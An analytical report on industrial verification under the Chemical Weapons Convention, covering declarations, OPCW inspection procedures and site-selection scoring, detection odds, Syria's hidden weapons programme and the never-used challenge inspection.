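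The special limit adds sites to the OPCW's list but not to those it can routinely inspect, because a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of a phosphorus chemical has already passed the general limit of 200 tonnes for unlisted organic chemicals. This seems backwards, since a plant with equipment and staff for phosphorus chemistry is probably closer to being able to make a nerve agent than one that makes 250 tonnes of acetone. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any location, including a site below the thresholds, though none has ever done so.

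The thresholds also don't determine what is legal. A state that made 20 tonnes of an unlisted poison for its army would violate the treaty, even though the poison wouldn't appear on any routine list.

### From the company to The Hague

Companies report to a national authority rather than directly to the OPCW. Each member state must set up this authority, which also deals with the OPCW and other governments. The state must also make it a crime for people and companies to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. These duties extend to foreign-owned companies on its territory.

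The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how this works in the UK. A team in the department acts as the national authority and contacts about 350 organisations a year, including companies, universities and government bodies. The organisations must by law provide the information and admit inspectors. They enter their figures in a secure database, and the authority compiles the national declaration and sends it to the OPCW through another secure system.

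A state must declare each year's activities within 90 days after the year ends. It must also declare its plans for Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before the year begins, and its plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites at least 60 days before. For OCPFs, it declares only past activities.

In 2025, one UK organisation declared past activity for Schedule 1 chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3, and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. A separate category for smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals had 253 organisations. The UK authority collects these smaller figures from the first gram but sends the OPCW only national totals. The OPCW therefore gets details of individual sites from at most 76 of the roughly 350 organisations.

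The number of organisations in Britain declaring unlisted organic chemicals also fell, from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, perhaps because bulk production has moved abroad.

National authorities can consider purpose more directly than the OPCW's routine checks do. In the UK, anyone who wants to make, hold or use a Schedule 1 chemical generally needs a licence, even for amounts too small to declare internationally. Eleven organisations held such licences for medical, pharmaceutical or research work in 2025, and two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals. Licence holders must report each year what they made and used. Trapp points out that states must restrict toxic chemicals to permitted purposes whether or not the chemicals are on a schedule. Enforcing the full ban is therefore mainly a matter for national law and depends on the government's willingness, so a national authority is of little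 help if the government itself is running the weapons programme.

### Checking one state's trade figures against another's

The treaty restricts trade most tightly for the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1. A state may send them only to another member state and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer. If the transfer is of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes, they may instead give notice at the time of the transfer. Such trade is rare, and the UK received only one shipment of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025.

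Since 2000, member states have also had to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only with a certificate from its government. In the certificate, that government names the final users, states the amounts and intended use, and promises that nobody will use the chemicals as weapons or resell them to another country.

Every year, each member state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported and exported, country by country. The OPCW can then compare the importing country's figures with the exporting country's. For most other parts of a declaration, it has only one government's account until an inspector visits.

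Suppose one state reports exporting 120 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a neighbour, and the neighbour reports importing 80. The missing 40 tonnes might have gone to a secret weapons programme. But the gap could also come from a cargo that left in December and arrived in January, because the two states would report it in different years. They may also count small shipments differently, since the UK counts from the first gram but not every state does. The importing state may not have submitted its declaration yet, or its customs office may have recorded the chemical under the wrong name.

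A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, but rarely evidence of a violation by itself. Sorting out the innocent cases takes a lot of work. At a workshop in Madrid in October 2024, 28 participants from 16 countries compared their methods for finding and resolving these discrepancies (OPCW, 2025).

Trade figures also can't reveal a chemical that a country both makes and misuses at home, or a shipment that both governments have agreed to hide. States don't report trade in unlisted organic chemicals.

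### How well states declare

According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 66 states declared activities for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six more reported by then that they had nothing to declare. The document appeared too soon after the deadline to include late declarations. The record for 2024 is more complete, and shows that 69 of the 90 states that declared activities (77 percent) did so on time.

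Of the 21 late declarations, Belgium's missed the deadline by a day, while Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late and one day before the next one was due. States are more punctual in declaring their plans for the coming year, probably because fewer states have anything to report, and the ones with plans to declare have large chemical industries and experienced officials. For 2026, 35 of the 37 states with Schedule 2 or 3 activities to declare sent their plans on time.

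The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that the number of states declaring late fell from 48 for activities in 2003 to eight for 2018. It rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in March 2020, as the pandemic was closing offices. For 2023, 20 states were late, and half of them submitted their declarations within 30 days of the deadline.

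The early years were worse than these figures suggest, because many states had not declared at all. Trapp reports that almost a third of the initial declarations, due 30 days after a state joins, were still missing at the end of 1999. The United States was slow to pass the necessary law and declare its industry. Many governments had underestimated the work, and some thought ratifying the treaty was enough. The OPCW mostly treated these failures as administrative problems and offered training and legal help. By the end of 2024 only Tonga still owed an initial declaration, so this patient approach seems to have succeeded in getting states to declare.

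Declaring on time is limited evidence of honesty, however, because a state can submit a false declaration on time. A missing declaration is also hard to interpret, because states with nothing to declare don't have to say so. For 2024, 101 of the 193 member states reported to the OPCW, including 11 that said they had nothing to declare. Most of the others probably had nothing to declare either. When eight states that had declared activities for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, the OPCW had to write and ask whether they still had anything to declare.

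### Industry's part in the negotiations

Chemical companies had not always supported a ban. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, part of the US industry made chemical weapons in the First World War and lobbied successfully against ratification of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use. The industry changed its view during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could badly damage their reputation.

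The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of US production capacity, began to support the talks in 1978. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no business, and opposing one would look bad. They also expected a treaty eventually and preferred to help write it. In 1987 the association's board formally committed the industry to the treaty, and executives from ten large companies met regularly with US officials.

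Other countries' industries joined in. In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production. Trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia promised to work with governments towards a ban on chemical weapons. They then set up a forum that met in Geneva to advise the diplomats, and industry experts helped design the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

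In June 1991 the associations proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that could make warfare agents or their precursors. The draft concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Wider inspections would spread the burden more fairly among competitors and make it riskier to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. In return, the associations wanted procedures that protected their business interests.

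The negotiators widened the inspections considerably, but less than the industry had proposed. The US government supported the idea at first, then pressed for a narrower definition because it worried that wider inspections would expose sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to spare their young chemical industries. The OCPF category, with its 200-tonne threshold, is apparently the resulting compromise.

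The chemical industry mainly feared losing its trade secrets. A company's advantage may lie in a catalyst, a temperature or the order of steps in a process, and inspection teams would include people from rival countries. Companies also worried that the figures they declared could reveal to competitors how much they were producing, and American firms feared that rivals might obtain those figures through freedom-of-information requests. Small firms had fewer staff to prepare the reports.

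The Office of Technology Assessment thought companies could manage the risk. They would know in advance that inspectors were coming and could cover sensitive equipment, and states could negotiate what inspectors would see at particular sites. The Office also pointed out that companies already faced industrial espionage by many other means, so inspections might add only a little to the risk.

The treaty protects commercial secrets in several ways. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and must keep it confidential. A member state can request the list of other countries' declared sites. For Schedule 2, the list includes the names of the chemicals each site handles, but not the amounts or the customers. Declarations for sites that make unlisted organic chemicals leave out most commercial secrets, so an inspector may arrive without knowing which chemical the site makes.

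## How chemical plants are chosen and inspected

The OPCW (2025) reports that it carried out 200 inspections of industrial sites in 2024, 137 of them at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), the plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. At OCPFs, inspectors try to confirm that the declaration is accurate and that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group. At sites that handle Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, they also check that nobody is diverting those chemicals to weapons.

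### Notice, briefing and tour

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains the procedure to British companies. The OPCW must give at least 120 hours' notice before its inspectors reach an OCPF. The UK can't refuse the inspection, and its national authority phones the company as soon as the notice arrives. Schedule 3 sites get the same notice, and Schedule 2 sites get 48 hours. For a Schedule 1 site, the OPCW has to give only 24 hours' notice before its team enters the country.

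Two to four inspectors land at Manchester. Officials open the inspection mandate, which names the site and sets out the team's aims, and check the equipment against an approved list. The inspectors must reach the site within 12 hours of landing. Two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down stay with them throughout the visit to help the company and to keep the inspectors within the treaty's limits.

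The company then gives the inspectors a briefing, which may last up to three hours but usually takes about one. The company explains what each plant on the site makes and in what quantities, where it stores any listed chemicals, and which areas it considers confidential. Inspectors rely on the briefing because an OCPF's declaration contains so little. They can ask for a short tour before agreeing on a plan with the company.

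The inspection itself may last no more than 24 hours at an OCPF or Schedule 3 site and 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit. In practice, inspectors try to keep to the site's normal working hours.

### Buildings, records and samples

Inspectors visit production plants, control rooms, laboratories and warehouses, and can ask to see disused plants. They also look at first-aid rooms, fire stations and security offices. The UK's checklist includes reactor materials, vapour detectors, air filters, fencing and first-aid medicines. These details are probably useful because anyone making a nerve agent would need corrosion-resistant equipment and ways to protect the staff. For example, a stock of nerve-agent antidotes at a solvent factory would be suspicious.

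The team then compares the declaration with the company's own records, such as production logs, invoices and delivery notes. For listed chemicals, inspectors work out a material balance:

opening stock + production + purchases = use + sales + waste + losses + closing stock

Suppose an ink factory starts the year with 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol and buys 50 more. Its records show that it used 47 tonnes, sold 3, sent 1 away as waste and has 4 left. That accounts for 55 of the 56 tonnes, so the inspectors would ask about the missing tonne. A spill, a faulty meter or a lost invoice could explain it. Inspectors check records from the past three years at Schedule 1 and 2 sites, but only one year at Schedule 3 sites.

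Checks at an OCPF are much looser. Inspectors count the plants and confirm that the previous year's total output was within the declared range. They don't have to account for every tonne, so a company could lose track of several tonnes of an unlisted chemical without making its declaration wrong.

Chemical analysis can show whether listed chemicals are present, but the OPCW rarely uses it. Six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling, compared with 11 of 241 in 2015 and none in 2021 and 2022. Site staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. The inspectors normally analyse them on site and send them to an outside laboratory only as a last resort. Most sampling takes place at Schedule 2 sites, so at almost every OCPF, inspectors rely on what they see, read and hear to conclude that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals.

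### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors in under agreed limits, so that companies can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. A company may remove papers from an office, cover equipment, log out of computers or let only one inspector into a sensitive area. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet from a larger set and see only that one. The company doesn't know which one they will pick, so hiding anything in any of them is risky.

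A company that uses managed access still has to show that it complies with the treaty. If it covers a reactor, it must find some other way to satisfy the inspectors about what the reactor makes. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use would look suspicious and lead to more questions.

The inspectors also protect the company's information by locking and sealing their workroom whenever they leave it. Before the inspectors go home, UK officials check that the team has erased its computers' hard drives and isn't taking any documents without the company's consent.

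### What the reports record

The team writes up its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing. The company and the national authority can correct mistakes and ask for changes to sensitive passages. Back in The Hague, the team leader reviews the findings with supervisors, and the OPCW usually issues a final report within two weeks. The OPCW grades any problems in three ways.

| Grade | Typical cause | Inspections in 2024 |
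|---|---|---|
| Further information needed | Wrong address, number of plants or production range | 108 |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant, or a badly wrong quantity | 11 |
| Uncertainty | Missing records or refused access, so that inspectors can't rule out diversion or Schedule 1 production | 0 |

Three further visits turned out to be wasted, because errors in the declarations had made the sites look eligible for inspection when they weren't.

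Inspectors found something to correct in more than half of the inspections, but almost all of the problems were in paperwork. States make similar mistakes in their trade figures. For 2023, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare.

An uncertainty is serious because it suggests to every other member state that the inspected country may be breaking the treaty. In the UK, a company that caused one by keeping poor records or refusing access could face prosecution. There were none in 2024, which means that inspectors got the access and records they needed at all 200 sites. This is weaker evidence that no site was hiding anything, because of the short visits and lack of sampling.

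### Sorting sites into pools

The OPCW can visit only a small fraction of OCPFs each year, so it chooses them by a weighted lottery. The treaty requires a random choice that takes account of fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member states. States have never agreed on how to use their proposals, so the OPCW leaves proposals out of the lottery. For that reason the method is officially still "interim", although some version of it has been in use since 2008. Before then, the OPCW first drew a country, with equal odds for each, and then a site within it.

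The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the current version of the selection method, which took effect in 2012. Each year the OPCW gives every site a relevance score. It then divides the sites it has never inspected in each country into thirds by score, with the top third going into pool A, the middle into pool B and the bottom into pool C. Sites it has already inspected go into pool D. The OPCW then combines each pool across all countries and draws sites from each of the four pools separately.

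The Director-General decides every year how many visits go to pool D. Pool D's share was 5 percent until 2011 and had risen to 20 percent by 2015, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015). Pools A, B and C get 85, 10 and 5 percent of the remaining visits. When pool D gets 20 percent, pool A gets 68 percent of all visits, pool B 8 percent and pool C 4 percent.

### Scoring two sites

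The relevance score, which the OPCW calls A15, is

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

The table applies it to two invented sites. One makes pesticides in four plants, which have a total output of 5,000 tonnes a year. One of these plants makes a phosphorus compound. The other site has a single plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of industrial alcohol. Inspectors have never visited either site.

| Factor | Meaning and possible values | Pesticide site | Alcohol site |
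|---|---|---|---|
| N^1.5 | N is the number of plants making unlisted organic chemicals | 4^1.5 = 8 | 1 |
| M | Site's yearly output: 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 | 3 | 1 |
| G | Type of product: 1, 3 or 7 | 7 | 1 |
| P | 7 if any plant makes a chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, otherwise 1 | 7 | 1 |
| A | 1 if there was no inspection in the past ten years, otherwise the years since the last one divided by 10 | 1 | 1 |
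| **A15** | | **1,176** | **1** |

If inspectors had visited the pesticide site three years earlier, A would be 0.3 and the score about 353.

Medium-sized sites get the highest value of M, probably because very large plants tend to make one product continuously and would be hard to convert. The product types come from trade categories that states already declare. Medicines and pesticides, among others, count for 7, while basic products such as alcohols and soaps count for 1. The OPCW based these values on what its inspectors had found at earlier visits.

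### Why a high score makes little difference

The OPCW's reviews found that once a site is in a pool, its score has very little effect on whether it is inspected. According to the *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), sites scoring less than 10 made up 14 percent of pool A for 2022 but 25 percent of the pool A sites chosen for inspection.

Each country in a pool gets geographical points and technical points, which determine its chance of being picked in each draw. A country with n sites in the pool gets 1 + √n / 2 geographical points. It gets 1 + √S / 2 technical points, where S is the sum of its sites' scores. The country's chance is the average of its share of all the geographical points and its share of all the technical points. The OPCW then divides that chance among the country's sites, splitting the geographical part equally and the technical part in proportion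 to the sites' scores.

The square roots strongly favour countries with few sites. Suppose pool A contained only two countries:

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in pool A | 100 | 1 |
| Score of each site | 100 | 4 |
| Geographical points | 6 | 1.5 |
| Technical points | 51 | 2 |
| Country's chance in one draw | 88% | 12% |
| Each site's chance in one draw | 0.9% | 12% |

Country Y's site scores only 4, but it is about 13 times as likely to be chosen as any one of the sites that score 100. It is in pool A only because the OPCW sorts each country's sites separately, so a country with only low-scoring sites still has some of them in the top pool.

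The pools steer visits towards more relevant sites. Median scores in 2022 were 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. Sites that scored 100 or more made up 22 percent of those open to inspection but 40 percent of planned visits.

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) concluded that the method only "partially achieves" its goals and recommended a better probability calculation. The 2023 report repeats the finding about scores but concludes that the method achieves its goals, and no longer recommends a change. The figures don't support this more favorable conclusion. In 2019, high-scoring sites were 16 percent of all sites and received 31 percent of visits, 1.9 times their share. In the plan for 2022, the ratio was slightly lower, at 1.8.

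### Disputes over where inspectors should go

Member states want the OPCW to concentrate on the most relevant plants and also to spread its visits widely, and these aims often conflict. Under guidelines from 2011, the OPCW should give priority to sites it has never inspected and visit at least 50 percent of the countries with eligible sites each year, preferably 60 percent. The plan for 2022 covered 42 of the 79 countries, or 53 percent.

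It is becoming harder for inspectors to spread their visits widely among these countries and still see new sites. Three quarters of the countries have few or no uninspected sites left, so a wide spread means returning to sites they have already inspected. Four or five will still have many uninspected sites after the others have run out.

The treaty also limits visits to each country's Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The combined limit is three visits a year plus 5 percent of the number of such sites, up to a maximum of 20, which a country reaches at 340 sites. The 2020 report gives the largest number of uninspected sites that any country had in each pool. If these figures all belong to the same country, it had about 940 uninspected sites. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need 47 years to see them all, even if every visit went to one of these sites.

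The OPCW changed its method for choosing sites in 2019, after the number of countries receiving OCPF visits had fallen over several years to 37 and some states had complained that inspectors kept returning to the same sites. The change made recently inspected sites less likely to be chosen again soon. The plan for 2020 covered 46 countries, but the OPCW did not expect the improvement to last, and the number had fallen to 41 by 2022. Planned repeat visits fell from 34 in 2020 to 16 in 2022.

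In 2024 states were still discussing how well the selection worked. Under a 2014 rule, for example, a site already inspected for its Schedule 2 chemicals counts as inspected when the OPCW draws OCPFs for inspection. This saves some companies from repeated visits, but the Schedule 2 inspectors may have paid less attention to the site's other plants.

### How many inspections, and at what cost

The latest full count, for the end of 2024, shows how differently the OPCW treats the four categories.

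| Category | Sites open to inspection | Visits in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year during the pandemic and has only partly recovered. In November 2025 the OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but called the 2027 budget preliminary and planned to review it in 2026. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India welcomed the budget but urged the OPCW to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027. The UK also welcomed the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

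The higher number for 2027 now looks doubtful. Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters on 23 November, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), puts the unpaid contributions at about €20 million and quotes Dallafior as saying that the OPCW would use the pause to reconsider its plans for 2027.

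The OPCW's 2026 budget includes €33.2 million for verification of all kinds. Industry inspections took 63 percent of inspectors' working days in 2024, and the rest went to old and abandoned chemical weapons, Syria and similar work. If the money is divided in the same proportion, each industry inspection costs roughly €100,000, including preparation and evaluation in The Hague. The OPCW saves on travel by combining inspections, as it did on 54 trips in 2024.

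### The chance of a visit

If a site has a chance p of a visit in any one year, and the draws are independent, its chance of at least one visit in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out 137 inspections a year across 4,441 "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). If every site is equally likely to be chosen, each has a 3.1 percent chance of inspection in a given year and about a 27 percent chance of at least one inspection in ten years (1 − 0.969^10). The chance reaches 50 percent after 22 years. In 2015, the OPCW allotted 169 of its 241 industry inspections to OCPFs. The same number today would raise the ten-year chance to 32 percent.

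The pools give plants very unequal chances of inspection. The next table uses an assumed split of 2,400 OCPFs that inspectors have never visited, divided equally among pools A, B and C, and 2,041 previously inspected ones in pool D. A fifth of the 137 visits go to pool D.

| Pool | Sites | Visits a year | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 93 | 11.6% | 71% |
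| B | 800 | 11 | 1.4% | 13% |
| C | 800 | 6 | 0.75% | 7% |
| D | 2,041 | 27 | 1.3% | 12% |

These are averages, and they assume that the yearly odds stay the same. A pool A site in a country with hundreds of others would have a much lower chance than 71 percent, and a small country's only pool A site would have a much higher one.

Inspectors may also visit a site and miss a violation. If they detect it with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. If every site is equally likely to be chosen and d is 0.5, a violation at one site has about a 14 percent chance of being detected within ten years. Nobody knows the real value of d. Five days' notice gives a site time to move chemicals and tidy its records, though it would be harder to remove a ventilation system or explain why it was there.

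### Whether such odds deter cheating

A government that used an ordinary pesticide plant to make a nerve agent would run a considerable risk of discovery. The plant would probably be in pool A, and the risk would add up over a programme lasting many years. Discovery would expose the whole state, so even a modest chance of it may deter a government that cares about its reputation. Spreading the work over several plants would increase the risk. At the uniform odds of 3.1 percent a year for each plant, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of five plants within ten years is 79 percent.

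However, a government could choose a site with much better odds of avoiding inspection. The OPCW publishes its formula, so officials can estimate their own sites' scores. A plant that inspectors have just visited moves into pool D, and they are unlikely to return for years. A site that makes less than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year and handles no listed ones isn't open to routine inspection, and neither is one that the state doesn't declare. The lottery therefore probably does more to keep declared commercial plants out of a weapons programme than to prevent a programme somewhere else. This still has some value, because a government using a secret site has to buy separate equipment and ingredients for it, and other governments may notice.

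Inspections are useful even when they find no violation. In 2024, inspectors requested further information in 108 reports. These requests should lead to better declarations, which improve the next year's draw because a site that declares the wrong number of plants gets the wrong score. Companies that expect a visit have a reason to keep their records in order. The UK receives about ten inspections a year, which gives its officials regular practice in dealing with companies and inspectors. Inspections also give other governments some assurance that a country will open its factories to foreign inspectors when the OPCW asks.

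## Syria's incomplete declaration and the unused challenge inspection

The OPCW chooses sites for routine inspection only from those that governments have declared. Syria is the best-documented case of a member state leaving part of a weapons programme out of its declaration. Inspectors suspected the omission from 2014, but they did not find the hidden bombs until 2026, after the government had fallen.

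### From accession to suspension

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and reportedly killed more than 1,000 people. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that Russia and the United States then pressed Syria to give up its chemical weapons, which let it avoid American airstrikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention on 14 September. The UN Security Council ordered Syria to declare all its chemical weapons and destroy them under international supervision.

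Syria declared 26 locations. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 have since been destroyed, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities (some locations presumably had more than one). Inspectors could do this by working through Syria's list, but they could not use it to learn whether Syria had left anything out.

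From 2014, a special OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with other evidence and raised 26 issues, such as chemical agents and munitions that seemed to be missing from it. Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Seven of the issues have been resolved, and the other 19 involve potentially large quantities of warfare agents and munitions.

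In July 2020 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to settle these issues, declare its remaining weapons and identify the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, but Syria still didn't submit a complete declaration.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

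Assad lost power in December 2024. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, went to Damascus two months later and spoke of a "reset" after eleven years of obstruction. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025.

The Director-General's report of 24 May 2026 gives the following figures.

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Locations that Syria had declared | 26 |
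| Further locations that may have been involved | More than 100 |
| Locations visited since March 2025 | More than 20 |
| Visited locations that Syria may have to declare | At least 4 |
| Samples taken | 19 |
| Issues resolved since 2014 | 7 of 26 |

Inspectors had therefore seen about a sixth of the known and suspected locations in 14 months. At that pace, the rest would take about six more years. The pace could improve, since the OPCW suspended its work in Syria for several weeks that spring for security reasons. Syria's ambassador to the UN has also complained that Israeli attacks disrupted some searches, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

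The biggest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared locations in the centre and on the northern coast. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency, says that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The bombs matched those from two attacks in 2017. Syria's new government then added to its declaration another production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents.

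In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

These finds confirm that Assad's government hid part of its programme, but they don't show how much chemical agent it kept. The 42 bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and other delivery equipment. The agents involved in the 19 open issues may still be hidden, or Assad's government may have used or destroyed them without keeping proper records.

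### How the gaps came to light

The OPCW's early suspicions came largely from gaps and contradictions in Syria's own account. These showed that the declaration was unreliable, but not where the missing weapons were.

Samples gave firmer evidence once inspectors knew where to look. In August 2025 they sampled badly corroded, buried barrels, and the samples contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples from the same barrels, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. The OPCW sent Syria a summary of those results in May, four months after the sampling.

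In interviews in August 2025, Assad's former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at one of the sites, a military base near Aleppo, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW and the Syrian authorities put off a visit because the area wasn't safe, and the OPCW asked the authorities to keep the cylinders where they were. Although the new government was cooperating with the OPCW, the cylinders were gone when inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day, they said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors went there and saw parts that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

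Documents may be more useful in the long run. Inspectors collected about 6,000 at the places they visited in 2025. The Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages in January 2026, and another three boxes with more than 7,500 pages in March. Experts can use such records to learn what a programme bought and made even after the materials are gone, but they need time to analyse them.

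It is unclear how much other countries' intelligence contributed. The OPCW attributes its list of more than 100 further locations only to "information available to the Secretariat", its own staff. Foreign governments probably supplied some of this information, since several had followed Syria's programme closely. Seven countries, including the United States, Turkey and France, have also supported Syria's search through a joint task force since March 2026.

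The change of government mattered most, because it gave inspectors access to places, people and papers that Assad's officials had withheld. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited the new government's cooperation with making the breakthrough possible (UN News, 2026). The earlier technical work also helped, by keeping the case open for a decade and giving inspectors specific questions to pursue once they had access.

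### How a challenge inspection works

The treaty allows any member state to request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, including undeclared sites and military bases. The accused state has no right to refuse. Only a state can make the request, so OPCW staff can't start a challenge inspection even if they strongly suspect a violation. The requesting state has to identify the site, describe the suspected violation and provide the information behind its concern.

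The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Trapp explains that this takes a three-quarters majority of the whole council, or 31 of its 41 members. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it.

The Verification Annex sets the timetable.

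| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notice to the accused state before inspectors reach its point of entry | At least 12 hours |
| Accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of arrival |
| Inspectors get access inside the area they asked to see | Within 108 hours of arrival |
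| Length of the inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more |
| Final report | Within 30 days of the end of the inspection |

With the minimum notice, an accused state could keep inspectors out of the site for 12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days, which is also the minimum notice for a routine visit to a plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals. During a challenge inspection, however, inspectors can spend much of this time at the edge of the site, where they watch the exits and may take samples, so removing a production line would be difficult. The state would still have plenty of time to load 75 cylinders onto a lorry, because the inspectors might not reach the site until 48 hours after it receives notice.

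The accused state can also use managed access, as companies do in routine inspections, and may limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular listed chemicals are present. Inspectors would have to negotiate these limits with a government that might be hiding something, at a site they had never seen.

Afterwards, the council reviews the report and decides whether the accused state has broken the treaty. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can discuss making the accuser pay some of the costs.

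### Why no state has requested one

No state has ever used this procedure, and governments rarely explain such decisions in public, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

One likely reason no state has requested a challenge inspection is the fear that it would find nothing. The requesting state must name a specific site and may have to reveal something about how it learned of the site. If the accused state has already moved the evidence, the inspection will seem to clear it, and the accuser will lose credibility and perhaps expose a source. The loss of the cylinders near Aleppo suggests this fear is reasonable, at least for weapons and materials that are easy to move.

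Governments may also worry about retaliation. A state that sends inspectors to a rival's military base can expect the rival to ask to inspect one of its own. Most governments have sites they would rather not show to foreigners, even if they have no chemical weapons. The risk of retaliation probably discourages states with large armed forces more than those with small ones, but the states with large forces also have the best intelligence on other countries' programmes.

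Powerful allies can do more to protect a government from the consequences of an inspection than from the inspection itself, which the voting rule makes hard to block. Most council decisions on substance require two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so 14 members can prevent the council from acting on a damaging report. The council can also take a serious case to the UN Security Council, where Russia, Assad's main ally, has a veto. A government that expects no action to follow has less reason to risk requesting an inspection.

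The best explanation for why no state requested a challenge inspection in Syria is probably that states already had another way to get inspectors in. The Executive Council's decision of September 2013 required the OPCW to inspect any site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General considered it unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. A government with a good tip therefore had little need for a challenge inspection. Yet this power didn't uncover the bombs while Assad was in power. Inspectors mainly lacked reliable information and a government willing to cooperate, and a challenge inspection would not have supplied either.

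Outside Syria, the availability of other channels is a weaker explanation for the lack of challenge inspections. The OPCW has made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine at Ukraine's request and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. But a state can invite such a visit only to its own territory, so it can't use one to search a suspected weapons site in another country. Chemical attacks have also been alleged in Sudan's civil war. Arias told the council in March 2026 that the OPCW had "no authority to act on its own initiative". It had not received a request backed by enough evidence. Other member states could have requested a challenge inspection in Sudan, but none did.

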